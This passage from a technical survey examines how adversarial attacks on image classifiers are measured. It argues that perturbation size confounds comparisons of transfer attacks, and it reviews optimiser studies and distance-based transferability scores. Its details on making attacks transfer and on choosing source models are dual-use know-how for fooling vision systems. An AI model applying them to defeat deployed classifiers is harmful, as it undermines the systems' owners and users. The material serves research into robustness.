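I-FGSM is different because, after the first few steps, it computes gradients at images far outside the final range. If the attack raises a value in 55 of its 100 steps and lowers it in the other 45, the net change is 10, which is exactly the limit at a clip range of 10. An ordinary run with ε = 10 would have followed only gradients from near the original image, and might have left the same value almost unchanged. The clipped version is closer to a majority vote over 100 gradients, and it uses more of the permitted change. This could help explain why I-FGSM beats FGSM over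 most of the table, although it transferred worse than FGSM in the experiments by Dong and colleagues and by Wang and colleagues. Another likely reason is that the results include the source model, on which iteration is a clear advantage.

With Carlini and Wagner's attack, the clipped image can be far from what the attack would produce at that size. The attack balances the size of the whole perturbation against its effect, so it makes large changes to the values where they have the most effect. Clipping shrinks those large changes and leaves the small ones alone. With a limit of 10, changes of 60 and 5 to two values become 10 and 5, so the first change goes from twelve times the second to only twice. Scaling the whole perturbation down would have kept the proportions. Carlini and Wagner point out that clipping between steps works poorly with complicated update rules such as momentum, because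 it unexpectedly changes the input to the next step. If the clipping comes after the last step, the algorithm can't adjust to it at all.

The learning rate of 7 probably distorts the comparison further. To keep every pixel value valid, Carlini and Wagner write it as

$$x' = \tfrac{1}{2}\left(\tanh(w) + 1\right)$$

and let an optimiser called Adam adjust w. In its first step, Adam moves each w by roughly the learning rate. A mid-grey value has w = 0, and at w = 7 it is 0.999999, practically white. If Foolbox's version follows the original here (the documentation says it is based on Carlini's code), the first step would turn most values almost black or white. After clipping to a range of 10, nearly all of them would differ from the original by exactly 10, much as with FGSM. Later steps may move many values back, so this is only a guess about the finished images. It does fit the results, though: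 the rates for Carlini and Wagner's attack stay within two points of FGSM's at every range in the table. What the study compared under that name may have had little in common with the attack as its inventors use it.

Clipping also can't enlarge a perturbation, only shrink it. When Petrov and Hospedales ran I-FGSM on the VGG ensemble, the attack converged so quickly that it didn't change the images enough to fool the Inception family, even at the larger ranges. DeepFool would be an extreme case, because an image with a perturbation RMSE of 0.9 would be nearly the same at a range of 10 as at 150. Unlike Carlini and Wagner's attack, DeepFool has no confidence setting that would push the image well past the decision boundary. The transfer experiment includes neither DeepFool nor contrast reduction, although those two attacks had shown the problem most clearly. Maho and colleagues later compared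 attacks by their success rate at each level of distortion instead of clipping finished images.

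## Equal maximum change, unequal total change

Two attacks with the same limit of 16 can't differ in perturbation size as much as DeepFool and contrast reduction do, but one attack's RMSE can still be two or three times the other's. Chen and colleagues argue that this difference explains part of the success of several well-known transfer attacks. It comes from how signed steps add up.

### How ten steps add up

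With the usual settings, I-FGSM takes ten steps, and each step raises or lowers every colour value by 1.6. The final change to a value is 1.6 times the difference between the number of steps up and the number of steps down.

| Steps one way | Steps the other way | Final change | Share of the largest possible squared change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0 | 16 | 100% |
| 9 | 1 | 12.8 | 64% |
| 8 | 2 | 9.6 | 36% |
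| 7 | 3 | 6.4 | 16% |
| 6 | 4 | 3.2 | 4% |
| 5 | 5 | 0 | 0% |

A single step in the wrong direction costs a fifth of the change, because it subtracts 1.6 where it could have added 1.6.

For the whole image, with T steps of size α that never hit the limit early, the total works out as

$$\mathrm{RMSE} = \alpha\sqrt{T + T(T-1)\,c}$$

where c is the cosine similarity of two steps, averaged over all pairs of steps. For signed steps this is the share of values that both steps move in the same direction, minus the share that they move in opposite directions. If all ten steps agree everywhere, c is 1 and the RMSE is 16. If the signs are random, c is 0 and the RMSE is about 5.1. Even then, about one value in 512 happens to move the same way ten times. In an image of 224 by 224 pixels that makes nearly 300 values with a change of 16, so both perturbations have an L∞ norm of 16.

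The RMSE also depends on the attack's settings. With T steps of size 16/T and random signs, it is 16/√T, so 100 steps would give only 1.6. In practice, smaller steps probably have the same sign more often, since the gradient changes less between them. Larger steps raise the RMSE. Wang, Ren and colleagues (2020), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting and Boosting Adversarial Transferability*, ran their attacks for 100 steps of size 2 under a limit of 16. If each value moved up or down at random under those settings, it would hit the limit repeatedly, and the RMSE would be about 9.8. A random start, which many versions of PGD use, can also raise the RMSE a lot. If the attacker draws each starting value uniformly from the permitted range, the RMSE is 9.2 before the first step.

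FGSM takes a single step, so nothing can cancel, and its RMSE stays close to 16.

### Why momentum enlarges the perturbation

Momentum makes the steps agree more often. With the decay factor μ at 1, Dong and colleagues point out, the running total g is simply the sum of all the normalised gradients so far, and a new gradient changes the direction of a step only if it outweighs that sum. Suppose the gradients for one colour value, in some convenient unit, are 3, −1, 2, −2, 1, −1, 2, −1, 1 and −2. I-FGSM takes five steps up and five down, and the value ends where it began. The running totals are 3, 2, 4, 2, 3, 2, 4, 3, 4 and 2, all of them positive, so MI-FGSM takes ten steps up and changes the value by 16. (In a real attack the two methods would soon be looking at different images and so at different gradients.)

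Dong and colleagues found, over 1,000 images on Inception v3, that successive steps had a higher cosine similarity in MI-FGSM than in I-FGSM. They argued that MI-FGSM transfers better mainly because steadier steps help the attack escape from regions where only the source model errs. They also suggested that steadier steps increase the L2 norm of the perturbation, which might help transfer. They did not test the two explanations against each other.

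The same two explanations fit some of their other results. When they raised the number of steps from 1 to 10, I-FGSM transferred less and less, while MI-FGSM's success rate stayed high. They took this as evidence that I-FGSM overfits the source model, but I-FGSM's perturbation probably also shrank as its success rate fell. With one step, I-FGSM is the same as FGSM and has an RMSE near 16, and each further step can cancel some of the earlier changes.

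They also concluded that MI-FGSM needs a smaller perturbation than I-FGSM to reach a given success rate on a victim model. That is true of the limit ε, which they varied, but may not be true of the total change. They used steps of size 1 here and increased the number of steps with ε. If there are ε steps and the signs are random, the RMSE is √ε, so I-FGSM's total change could be as low as 6 at a limit of 36. MI-FGSM's could well be larger than that at a limit of 16.

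*Looking From the Future* (2024) contains a similar calculation for a method that averages the perturbations of several steps. Each signed perturbation has the largest L2 norm the limit allows, but their average has a smaller norm unless they are identical, which would happen only if the model were strictly linear.

### The study of seven optimisers

Chen and colleagues set out to measure how much this matters. Finding a perturbation is an optimisation problem, much like training a network, so they borrowed seven optimisers from training and used each as an attack:

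- plain gradient descent, the basis of FGSM and PGD
- gradient descent with momentum
- Nesterov's accelerated version, which looks ahead along the accumulated direction before correcting it
- Adam, which scales each value's step by the recent size of its gradient
- L-Adam and AdaBelief, two variants of Adam
- M-SVAG, which is momentum with an adjustment for how much each gradient varies

The source models were VGG16, ResNet50, Inception v3 and DenseNet121. Six of the nine victims were ordinary networks (VGG19, ResNet152, DenseNet201, Inception-ResNet v2, Xception and NASNetLarge), and the other three were adversarially trained. The limit was 16 throughout, and the success rate is the average over the nine victims.

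The study gives rough RMSE figures for the best-known attacks under this limit. The last column below uses the formula above to estimate how much ten steps of 1.6 would have to agree to produce each figure. This is only a guide, since the study doesn't fix the number of steps.

| Attack | RMSE | Share of the largest possible squared change | Average cosine similarity of the steps |
|---|---|---|---|
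| PGD | about 7 | 19% | 0.10 |
| PGD with momentum or Nesterov | about 12 | 56% | 0.51 |
| FGSM | close to 16 | nearly 100% | one step only |

The momentum variants make perturbations about 70% larger than PGD's, and FGSM makes them about 130% larger. Square attack, which queries the victim model and uses the maximum allowed change at every attempt, makes perturbations about as large as FGSM's. *Attacking Perceptual Similarity Metrics* (2023) also found a lower RMSE for PGD than for FGSM, in attacks on measures of image similarity rather than on classifiers.

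Chen and colleagues attribute PGD's small total change to sparse gradients, which are very large for a few pixels and small for most. Sparsity can't fully explain the result when the steps are signed, because the sign function ignores a gradient's size. But a gradient close to zero changes sign easily, so the many pixels with weak gradients probably move back and forth.

### Three tests of the effect of size

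In the first test, Chen and colleagues ran every optimiser until the source model's loss reached the same value, then compared RMSE with transfer. (They give the loss value as 0.03. As an ordinary cross-entropy, that would mean a probability of 97% for the correct class, so they presumably used another scale.) The Adam family produced the largest perturbations and transferred best, while momentum and Nesterov produced the smallest and transferred worst. Gradient descent and M-SVAG fell in between, but gradient descent transferred slightly less well than M-SVAG despite its larger perturbations. The pattern was about the same for all four source models.

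Momentum comes last, behind plain gradient descent, which is odd because the same study puts PGD at 7 and its momentum variants at 12. A likely explanation is that the study's update rule has no sign function, so each value moves in proportion to its gradient. Momentum speeds up this kind of search, and a faster search may reach the required loss after a shorter distance. Adam's scaling lets values with weak gradients move almost as far as the others, which makes it resemble a signed attack. If the study did use a sign function and the formula omits it by mistake, the contradiction has no obvious explanation. The result still gives some support to the argument that larger perturbations transfer better, because momentum usually improves transfer, but here it made the perturbation smaller and transfer worse.

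The second test enlarged the perturbations on purpose by rewarding their length:

$$L' = L + \gamma\,\|x - x_{\mathrm{org}}\|_2$$

Here L is the usual loss, x_org the original image and γ a positive weight. The gradient of the added term points along the current perturbation, so it pushes every value further in the direction it has already moved. The attacks again stopped at a fixed value of L, but the perturbations were now larger, and transfer improved for every optimiser on every source model.

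Chen and colleagues say that only RMSE varied, but this can't be quite right. Two perturbations with the same direction but different lengths will normally give the source model different losses, so if the losses are equal and the lengths are not, the directions must differ too. The longer perturbation changes the source model's loss less per unit of length, so it may be less closely fitted to that model, which could also improve transfer. The first test has the same problem.

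Only the third test holds perturbation size constant. After some tuning of their settings, the attacks ran until the perturbation reached an RMSE of 15. For any given source model, nearly all the optimisers produced adversarial examples that transferred about equally well. Chen and colleagues conclude that the choice of optimiser hardly matters once perturbation size is fixed.

### An RMSE of 15 under a limit of 16

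An RMSE of 15 is close to the maximum of 16. The squared change is 225/256, or 88%, of the largest possible, so at most 12% of the values can stay unchanged. All the optimisers therefore had to change nearly the whole image by nearly the full amount, and could hardly differ in which pixels they changed most. PGD's usual RMSE is 7, so its squared change had to grow more than fourfold. To reach an RMSE of 15 in ten steps of 1.6, any two steps would have to agree on the direction of change for about 93% of the values.

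An RMSE of 15 doesn't determine the sign of each change. Random noise that moves every value up or down by 16 has a larger RMSE, but there is no reason to expect it to transfer like an attack. The seven optimisers probably produced similar signs because they all used gradients from the same source model with the same loss. This would explain why they transferred alike, but attacks that change the gradient itself may transfer differently. The study included no input transformations and no losses based on the source model's internal features.

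A test at an RMSE of 7 would be more informative. PGD reaches that size by itself, and because it uses only 19% of the largest possible squared change, the optimisers could differ much more in how they spread the change. If their examples still transferred equally well, the evidence that size explains transfer would be considerably stronger.

### Better transfer without a larger change

FGSM offers a simple way to check whether the direction of a perturbation matters. Under a given limit on maximum change, no attack can change an image much more in total than FGSM does. So if another attack under the same limit transfers better, a larger total change can't be the reason.

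Dong and colleagues report results of this kind from an experiment with four networks. They attacked three of the networks together and tested the resulting images on the fourth. They limited the maximum change to 16, and all the networks classified the original images correctly.

| Victim (the other three are the sources) | FGSM | I-FGSM | MI-FGSM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inception v3 | 45.7% | 72.1% | 87.9% |
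| Inception v4 | 39.9% | 61.0% | 81.2% |
| Inception-ResNet v2 | 38.8% | 54.4% | 76.5% |
| ResNet-152 | 35.9% | 43.5% | 69.6% |

I-FGSM beat FGSM on all four victims, by up to 26 points, although its total change was almost certainly smaller. With a single source model, FGSM usually scored higher, though from Inception v4 to Inception v3 I-FGSM scored 35.8% and FGSM 32.7%. The size of FGSM's perturbation can therefore explain at most part of its performance. A plausible explanation is that iteration finds better directions when the attack can't overfit a single network, and that this outweighs its smaller total change.

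The 2026 benchmark by Wang and colleagues shows larger gaps. GRA has an average success rate of 65.4% on the 12 victims, compared with 28.7% for FGSM and 33.1% for MI-FGSM. Its lead of almost 37 points over FGSM must come from the direction of the perturbation, unless a larger perturbation reduces transfer. OPS, an input-transformation attack, averages 90.4% on the same victims under the same limit.

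MI-FGSM leads I-FGSM by 11.5 points in the benchmark, but its perturbation is probably much larger, and the comparison with FGSM can't show how much of the lead comes from direction. Some later attacks are hard to compare for the same reason. PI-FGSM takes enlarged steps and spreads any change beyond the limit to the surrounding pixels, which probably brings more of the image close to the limit. AI-FGTM replaces the sign with a smooth function that moves a value less when its gradient is weak, so it may well change the image less than MI-FGSM. Its average success rate is 31.0%, about two points below MI-FGSM's, and a smaller total change might explain the difference. Wang and colleagues cite AI-FGTM as a newer attack that fails to beat an older one, but they compare success rates without the RMSE.

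In one experiment, with ResNets and DenseNets as sources and victims, Wang, Ren and colleagues varied the attack's settings but stopped every run at the same L2 norm. They compared the average interaction between a perturbation's changed values with the perturbation's effect on the victim's logits. Interaction measures how much the changed values depend on one another. If changing either of two values alone brings the source model 1 unit closer to a wrong answer, and changing both brings it 5 units closer, their interaction is 3. (The full definition averages this over many combinations of the other values.) Perturbations with more interaction transferred less well. The researchers' explanation is that values which only work together are closely fitted to the source model.

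In that experiment, perturbations of equal L2 size differed in how well they transferred. But the experiment didn't limit the largest change, so the maximum could vary while the total stayed fixed. Wang, Ren and colleagues also thought that the original momentum attack couldn't be compared fairly with ordinary iteration, because the two produce perturbations of different sizes and interaction is sensitive to size. So they studied a version that averages the gradients instead of adding them up.

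These results make both causes credible. Perturbation size probably explains a good part of the differences among simple iterative attacks, which follow much the same gradients but differ in how much of the allowed change they use. It can't explain why the best recent attacks beat FGSM by a wide margin.

### Total size in studies since 2024

Chen and colleagues recommended that researchers report RMSE alongside the L∞ limit or, better still, keep RMSE equal across the attacks they compare. The practice doesn't seem to have spread. Wang and colleagues use the success rate as their only measure of transfer, and their list of neglected issues includes model weights, file formats and computing requirements, but not the total size of the perturbation.

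A more common precaution is to repeat the comparison with an L2 limit in place of the L∞ limit. Three studies from May 2025 did this:

- *Towards more transferable adversarial attack in black-box manner* (2025) adjusts the L2 limit to the number of values in the image. The new attack, ScorePGD, came first under this limit as it had under the L∞ limit.
- *One Surrogate to Fool Them All* (2025) uses an L2 limit of 20. For pixel values between 0 and 1 and images of 224 by 224 pixels, that is an RMSE of about 13 on the 0 to 255 scale. The new attack again transferred best.
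- *X-Transfer Attacks* (2025) has L2 results for universal perturbations, where the attacker adds the same perturbation to every image. They agree with its main findings.

Such tests show that an attack's advantage doesn't depend on the choice of norm, but an equal L2 limit doesn't guarantee an equal L2 size. If an attack takes ten steps, each a tenth of the permitted length, it reaches the limit only when they all point the same way. Ten steps at right angles to one another cover just 32% of the distance, the same fraction as ten random signed steps under an L∞ limit. Dong and colleagues had already run a test of this kind in 2017, with an L2 limit equivalent to an RMSE of 16. In one case they attacked six networks together and tried the images on Inception v3. The one-step attack, which uses the whole permitted length, fooled it on 52.7% of images, plain iteration on 65.3% and momentum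 on 89.7%. Since the two iterative attacks can't have been larger than the one-step attack, their higher success rates are further evidence that a perturbation's direction affects how well it transfers. We can't tell how much of momentum's lead over plain iteration is due to size, because Dong and colleagues don't give either attack's final L2 norm.

Another approach is to lower the L∞ limit. For untargeted attacks, *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026) proposes 4/255, to reduce the chance that an attack succeeds merely by visibly distorting the image. It also proposes targeted attacks at 16/255, since general distortion rarely leads to one particular wrong answer. A lower limit shrinks every perturbation, but the ratio between the sizes of different attacks' perturbations can stay the same. At a limit of 4, FGSM has an RMSE of 4, still about three times the 1.3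 of ten random steps.

An attacker can limit the total and the maximum change together, at least with full access to the model. *How Much Do ℓ1 Attacks Need Concentrated Perturbations?* (2026) adds a cap on the largest change to attacks that limit the L1 norm, the sum of all the absolute changes. With a cap of 16 on the 0 to 255 scale, the APGD-L1 attack fooled a CIFAR-10 network on 92% of images when the cap applied during the search, but on only 47% when it was imposed afterwards. For a second attack, FMN-L1, the rates were 92% and 4%. Trimming a finished perturbation, as Petrov and Hospedales did in their transfer experiments, can therefore make an attack look much weaker than if it had worked within the same limits from the start.

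## Measuring success against size

A success rate at one perturbation limit is a single point on the success-size curve, which shows the rate at every perturbation size. An attack that fools a victim model on 40% of images at a limit of 16 might fool it on 35% at a limit of 8, or on only 5%. The full curve can therefore distinguish two attacks that have the same success rate at one limit.

One way to draw the curve is to rerun a fixed-limit attack at many limits. Another is to find the smallest perturbation that works on each image, then count the images whose smallest perturbation is below each size. *Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness* (2019) plots accuracy against the limit for eight CIFAR-10 models, and some of the curves are for transferred examples. *A Comprehensive Study on Robustness of Image Classification Models* (2023) uses a binary search to find the smallest limit that causes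 an error on each image. Both studies mainly compare how robust the models are. Maho and colleagues used the image-by-image approach to measure transfer and reduced the curve to a score.

### Searching along one direction

Their method discards the length of the perturbation found on the source model and keeps only its direction u, rescaled to an RMSE of 1. For each image, they then look for the smallest multiple of u that makes the victim wrong:

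$$d = \min\{\delta : \arg\max_k f_{t,k}(x+\delta u) \neq y\}$$

Here f_{t,k} is the probability that the victim model t assigns to class k. Since u has an RMSE of 1, d is the RMSE of the final perturbation.

Suppose DeepFool makes a perturbation with an RMSE of 0.5 that fools the source model but not the victim. If the victim first gives a wrong answer when the perturbation is multiplied by eight, d is 4. Scaling avoids the problem that Petrov and Hospedales had with DeepFool's tiny perturbations and, unlike clipping, keeps the perturbation's proportions.

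The limit used during the attack hardly changes the success-size curve under this procedure. Maho and colleagues ran three transfer attacks with limits of 4, 8 and 16, and each attack's curve was nearly the same at all three. A single run is therefore enough to draw the whole curve, at least for these attacks. Maho and colleagues chose a limit of 8.

However, scaling also multiplies the largest change. A perturbation with an RMSE of 5 could change some values by 60, far beyond the usual limit of 16, so the method can't replace a test under an L∞ limit.

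### From the curve to a score

An average d of 5 could be a good result on one victim and a poor one on another. Maho and colleagues therefore compare the transfer attack with two others on the same victim, a direct (white-box) attack and a query-based (more precisely, decision-based) one. If P(D) is the share of images on which an attack succeeds with an RMSE below D, the score for source s and victim t is

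$$T_{s,t} = \frac{\int_0^\infty \left(P_{s,t}(D) - P_t^{\mathrm{query}}(D)\right) dD}{\int_0^\infty \left(P_t^{\mathrm{direct}}(D) - P_t^{\mathrm{query}}(D)\right) dD}$$

The score is 1 if the transfer attack does as well as the direct attack and 0 if it does as well as the query-based one. It is negative if the transfer attack needs larger changes than the query-based attack.

The integrals look harder than they are. The area between two success-size curves is just the difference between the two attacks' average distances, so for n images the score becomes

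$$\hat{T}_{s,t} = \frac{\sum_j \left(d_j^{\mathrm{query}} - d_j^{\mathrm{transfer}}\right)}{\sum_j \left(d_j^{\mathrm{query}} - d_j^{\mathrm{direct}}\right)}$$

Here is an invented example with three images:

| Image | Direct attack | Transfer attack | Query-based attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2 | 2 | 6 |
| 2 | 0.4 | 5 | 9 |
| 3 | 0.6 | 8 | 12 |
| Sum | 1.2 | 15 | 27 |

The score is (27 − 15)/(27 − 1.2) = 12/25.8, or about 0.47. The curves show that, within an RMSE of 5, the direct attack fools the victim on all three images, the transfer attack on two and the query-based attack on none.

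A transfer attack with a score near 0.5 can need a perturbation many times larger than the direct attack, which has full access to the victim, because the scale is linear and the direct attack's distance is very close to zero. Against one victim, CoatLite-small, the direct attack reached a success rate of 50% at an RMSE of 0.19, and the query-based attack reached it at 9.7. If these were the average distances, a transfer attack with a score of 0.5 would need an RMSE of 4.9, which is half of what the query-based attack needs but 26 times what the direct attack needs. When the direct attack is this strong, the score is roughly 1 minus the ratio of the transfer distance to the query-based distance.

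### Results over 48 models

Maho and colleagues used 48 ImageNet classifiers, one of them adversarially trained, and 100 images that all 48 classified correctly. They tested the transfer attacks DI, TAIG and DWP. TAIG combines input transformations with integrated gradients, which add up gradients along a path to the image. DWP removes some of the source network's weights to get several slightly different sources. For each image, the direct reference was the smallest perturbation found by DeepFool, I-FGSM, PGD or BP (a fast attack that minimizes the perturbation). The query-based reference was the smallest found by three decision-based attacks, each with 2,000 queries.

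They first scored every pair of models with DI, and more of the scores were negative than positive. One vision transformer, PiT-small-distilled, was a good source for any victim, while DPN68b was always a bad source. The adversarially trained ResNet-50 was very hard to attack. Models with similar architectures usually transferred well to each other, with scores close to 0.7 within the MobileNetV2 and RexNet families, but there were exceptions, such as ConViT, which transferred extremely well to Twins despite their very different designs.

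The main results excluded sources from the victim's own family, which left about 45 candidates per victim. DI scored 0.52 on average if the attacker knew the best source for each image, and −0.16 if the attacker picked a source at random. With one source for all images, even the best choice scored below 0.5. One source typically did much better than the others, but only on about 60% of the images.

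The best-source figure assumes perfect knowledge, so it is an upper bound for the models in the pool. *What Makes Adversarial Examples Transfer Across Deepfake Detectors?* (2026) uses a similar bound, which it calls an oracle. To measure the worst case within the pool, the oracle allows every detector except the victim as a source, but it counts successes instead of measuring distances.

Maho and colleagues also reused the four direct attacks for transfer, by running them on the source model and extending their perturbations in the same way:

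| Attack | Best source for each image | Source chosen by FiT |
|---|---|---|
| DI | 0.52 | 0.40 |
| TAIG | 0.46 | 0.27 |
| DWP | 0.34 | 0.12 |
| PGD | 0.29 | −0.01 |
| I-FGSM | 0.29 | −0.03 |
| BP | 0.27 | −0.06 |
| DeepFool | 0.03 | −0.34 |
| Best of all seven | 0.65 | 0.48 |

(FiT is their method for choosing a source, explained below. Their text gives BP's 0.27 as the best score for a direct attack, but their table has 0.29 for PGD and I-FGSM.)

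DI is clearly better than the direct attacks on average, but not on every image. DeepFool and BP beat it where a small change was enough to fool the victim, and DI did much better where a larger change was needed. This is why the bottom row, where the attacker can choose the attack as well as the source, is higher than DI alone. A single success rate at a limit of 16 would hide this difference, because it doesn't distinguish an image that needed an RMSE of 1 from one that needed 12.

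### Choosing a source without knowing the victim

A real attacker doesn't know the best source in advance. FiT estimates it by multiplying two numbers:

$$\mathrm{FiT}(s,t,x) = \mathrm{ModSim}(s,t) \times \mathrm{TransQ}(s,x)$$

ModSim measures how similar the source and the victim are. The attacker sends 200 unaltered images to the victim and compares its answers with the source's. TransQ measures how well the perturbation for this particular image transfers in general. To compute it, the attacker needs only his own collection of models. He finds the distance d at which the perturbation fools each model, then divides 1 by the average distance. He uses the source with the highest product of ModSim and TransQ.

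| How the attacker chooses | DI | TAIG | DWP |
|---|---|---|---|
| One source, at random | −0.16 | −0.12 | −0.72 |
| One source, by success rate | −0.21 | −0.24 | −1.14 |
| One source, by ModSim | 0.18 | 0.12 | −0.39 |
| One source, by TransQ | 0.38 | 0.24 | 0.10 |
| One source, by FiT | 0.40 | 0.27 | 0.12 |
| Three sources, at random | 0.43 | 0.40 | 0.02 |
| Three sources, by FiT | 0.64 | 0.55 | 0.35 |
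| The best three sources | 0.72 | 0.62 | 0.46 |

Most of the improvement comes from TransQ. Adding ModSim, which uses 200 queries, raises DI's score only from 0.38 to 0.40, a small gain compared with the spread of about 0.13 that the study reports for these scores. ModSim is also limited because it measures similarity, which is the same in both directions, while transfer success depends on direction. *Towards Predicting the Success of Transfer-based Attacks by Quantifying Shared Feature Representations* (2024) found this with FGSM on a MobileNet and a ResNet, where the success of an attack from one model to the other gave no insight into its success in the opposite direction.

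An attacker who can run several sources at once may not need FiT, because for DI and TAIG, an ensemble of three random sources beats one carefully chosen source. But adding more sources isn't a substitute for choosing them well. Against the victim xCiT-nano, an ensemble of 20 random models scored 0.47, while three models chosen by FiT scored 0.56.

The second row of the table is the most relevant to measurement. Choosing a source by its success rate (apparently on the attacker's other models) did no better than choosing at random. For DI and TAIG the difference is well within the spread of the scores, but nothing suggests that the success rate helped with any of the three attacks.

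### Robust sources and the plain success rate

Maho and colleagues attribute this to perturbation size. Only a large perturbation can fool a robust model, so an attack on one will make large perturbations, and perturbations that large will fool most weaker models in any direction.

For example, suppose a smallest-change attack needs an RMSE of 8 to fool a robust source, and the victim fails at 5 along the same direction. The finished image fools the victim. Now suppose the attack needs only 0.4 to fool a weak source, and the victim fails at 0.8 along that direction. The finished image stops at 0.4, so it doesn't fool the victim. If every image behaved like this, the success rate would be 100% for the robust source and 0% for the weak one, even though the weak source gives a far better direction, which needs less than a sixth of the change to fool the victim.

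The argument is strongest for attacks that stop when they have fooled the source. Under a common L∞ limit, a robust source can't lead to arbitrarily large perturbations, so if robust sources still transfer better, they are probably finding better directions too. The evidence is mixed:

- *Defense That Attacks* (2025), subtitled *How Robust Models Become Better Attackers*, argues that they do, using attacks such as PGD under an L∞ limit.
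- *Everywhere Attack* (2025) reports much stronger targeted transfer from two slightly robust ResNets than from ordinary sources.
- *On the Trade-Off Between Transparency and Security in Adversarial Machine Learning* (2025) found no clear relation between a source's robustness and its transfer to other defended CIFAR-10 models. The correlations for nine attacks lay between −0.5 and 0.5. With only one source from each tenth of the robustness ranking, though, a moderate effect would be easy to miss.

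*Why Does Little Robustness Help?* (2023) explains transfer by the smoothness of the source model and the similarity of its gradients to the victim model's, and suggests that the best trade-off between them may depend on the perturbation limit. Smoothness could also improve transfer by making perturbations larger, since fewer attack steps cancel out when the gradient is steadier.

*Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* also warns that a high success rate can result from the choice of source model under a permissive protocol. Plotting success rate against perturbation size for each source model would show whether examples from a robust source fool the victim model with smaller perturbations or succeed more often only because their perturbations are larger.

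### Weaknesses of the score

The search along u needs feedback from the victim, so the score doesn't measure a one-shot attack. Maho and colleagues assume an oracle that gives the exact distance d, and say that this shows transferability at its best. A real attacker would have to estimate d. For distances up to 128, repeatedly halving the interval would take seven queries to estimate d to within 1, provided that the victim misclassifies at every distance beyond the first one that fools it.

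An attacker without feedback can't fit the perturbation to each image, but we can still read his success rate off the curve. If he scales every perturbation in the three-image example to an RMSE of 5, he fools the victim on two images, again assuming that a victim fooled at 2 is still fooled at 5. The score, however, depends on the individual distances of 2, 5 and 8, which he can't find.

The score also doesn't account for how many queries each attack makes. The query-based reference is the best of three attacks with 2,000 queries each, which adds up to as many as 6,000 queries per image. The transfer attack needs a few queries per image, plus FiT's 200, which the attacker makes only once for each victim. Maho and colleagues conclude that transfer attacks perform worse than query-based attacks on average, and that this greatly reduces the threat from transfer. That conclusion is fair for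 perturbation size, but an attacker might accept a somewhat larger perturbation to avoid thousands of queries, which cost money and may attract attention.

The score depends on the reference attacks, mostly on the query-based one. In the three-image example, with the transfer attack unchanged, a better query-based attack that halves the distances to 3, 4.5 and 6 lowers the score from 0.47 to −0.12, and a worse one that doubles the original distances raises it to 0.74. Doubling the direct attack's distances only moves the score to 0.49. So a score from 2023 would not be comparable with one that uses today's best query-based attacks.

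Benchmarks of direct attacks have the same difficulty. *AttackBench* (2024) scores an attack by the area between its curve and the curve of the best reference attack. *Adversarial Frontiers* (2026) notes that this score is by definition relative to a predefined pool of attacks.

The references affect the score more than they affect the ranking of attacks. On one victim, with the same images and references, the attack with the shortest average distance always has the highest score. The references can affect the ranking when researchers average scores over victims, because they determine how much weight each victim gets. If an attack shortens its average distance by 1, its score rises by 1/(9 − 0.4), or 0.12, on the victim in the example. On a victim where the query-based attack needs 20 instead of 9, the same improvement would raise the score by only 0.05.

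Because the score compares averages, a few images can also dominate it. If the third image in the example needed a distance of 88 instead of 8, the score would fall from 0.47 to −2.64, although the attack would be just as good on the other two. The study's examples include distances this large. For a picture of a mouse, the best source gave a distance of 5.6, a random one 35.9 and the worst 87.8. For a picture of a tram, the worst source gave 128.7, which is more than the step from mid-grey to black. In both worst cases the victim model labelled the image "jigsaw puzzle", and Maho and colleagues say that the perturbation destroyed the image entirely.

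A negative average therefore doesn't mean transfer was worse than the query-based attack on most images. But outliers probably don't explain all the negative scores, because almost half the possible sources did worse than the query-based attack against CoatLite-small.

The score doesn't seem to have caught on, and the 2026 benchmark by Wang and colleagues doesn't use it.

### Weighting each success by its size

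A simpler idea is to keep the finished images and give more credit for small perturbations. Liu, Zhang and Zhang (2022), in *Towards Transferable Unrestricted Adversarial Examples with Minimum Changes*, define the score

$$S = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbb{1}\left(g(x'_i) \neq y_i\right)\cdot F\left(D(x_i, x'_i)\right)$$

where x′ᵢ is the altered image, g the victim, D the size of the perturbation and F a reward that falls as D grows. A failure counts as zero, however large the perturbation was. The score is equal to the success rate times the average reward of the successes. In their experiments, the reward is 1/ε, so a success at a limit of 8 counts twice as much as one at 16.

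Multiplying success rate by average reward can reverse a ranking based on success rate alone. DI-FGSM had a success rate of 61.1% and an average reward of 0.0759, which corresponds to a perturbation limit of about 13. The product is 4.64%. DTI-FGSM, which also smooths the gradient across neighbouring pixels, had a lower success rate of 57.3% but a higher reward of 0.1101, which corresponds to a limit of about 9. Its product is 6.31%. (The published table has 5.68%, which doesn't match the two factors and may be a copying error from the row above.) Each attack appears at the limit that gave it the highest score, so the choice of reward also affects the perturbation size at which each attack is compared.

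The reward of 1/ε strongly favors tiny perturbations. An attack that fools the victim on 6% of images at a limit of 1 scores 6%, more than the 5.6% of an attack that fools it on 90% at a limit of 16. Petrov and Hospedales' results for I-FGSM show that changing the formula can reverse the ranking. The success rate was 48% at a clip range of 10 and 81% at a range of 30. The smaller perturbation scores higher if the reward is 1 divided by the range (4.8% to 2.7%), but the larger one scores higher if the reward is 1 minus a hundredth of the range (57% to 43%).

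Scores also aren't directly comparable when ε is measured in different units. In the same study, attacks that alter the style of an image score around 30%, compared with at most 11% for attacks with a limit on pixel changes. For the pixel attacks, ε is that limit, and its maximum was 20. For the style attacks, ε is the factor by which certain internal features may grow or shrink, and its maximum was 3.5, so the higher scores don't show that the style attacks are better.

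Liu and colleagues designed an attack to suit their score. It raises the perturbation limit in five steps, up to 20, and stops when a separate validation model gives the correct class a low enough probability, so easy images get small perturbations. At the same average reward, its success rate was up to 16.1 percentage points higher than with a fixed limit. The attack sizes each perturbation without querying the victim model, but the researchers used feedback from the victim to choose the stopping probability.

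A competition at the CVPR conference in 2021 used the same type of score, but with human referees instead of a formula. They rated the quality of each image from 1 to 5, and a successful image scored its rating divided by 5, or zero if its meaning had changed. Liu and colleagues won against 1,558 other teams. Using human ratings avoids having to choose a formula for size, but the ratings are expensive and other researchers can't reproduce them exactly.

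### Averaging over several limits

The remaining option is to average the success rate over a range of sizes. Bouniot and colleagues do this with accuracy in order to compare defences: they take the area under the curve from 0 to a maximum size and divide it by that maximum. The same calculation works for transfer. With a maximum of E and a distance dⱼ for each image, it gives

$$\frac{1}{E}\int_0^E P(D)\,dD = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n}\max\left(0,\; 1-\frac{d_j}{E}\right)$$

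The right-hand side shows that this is another reward-weighted score. A success with no change would count fully, one with a change half the maximum size counts half, and anything beyond the maximum counts as a failure.

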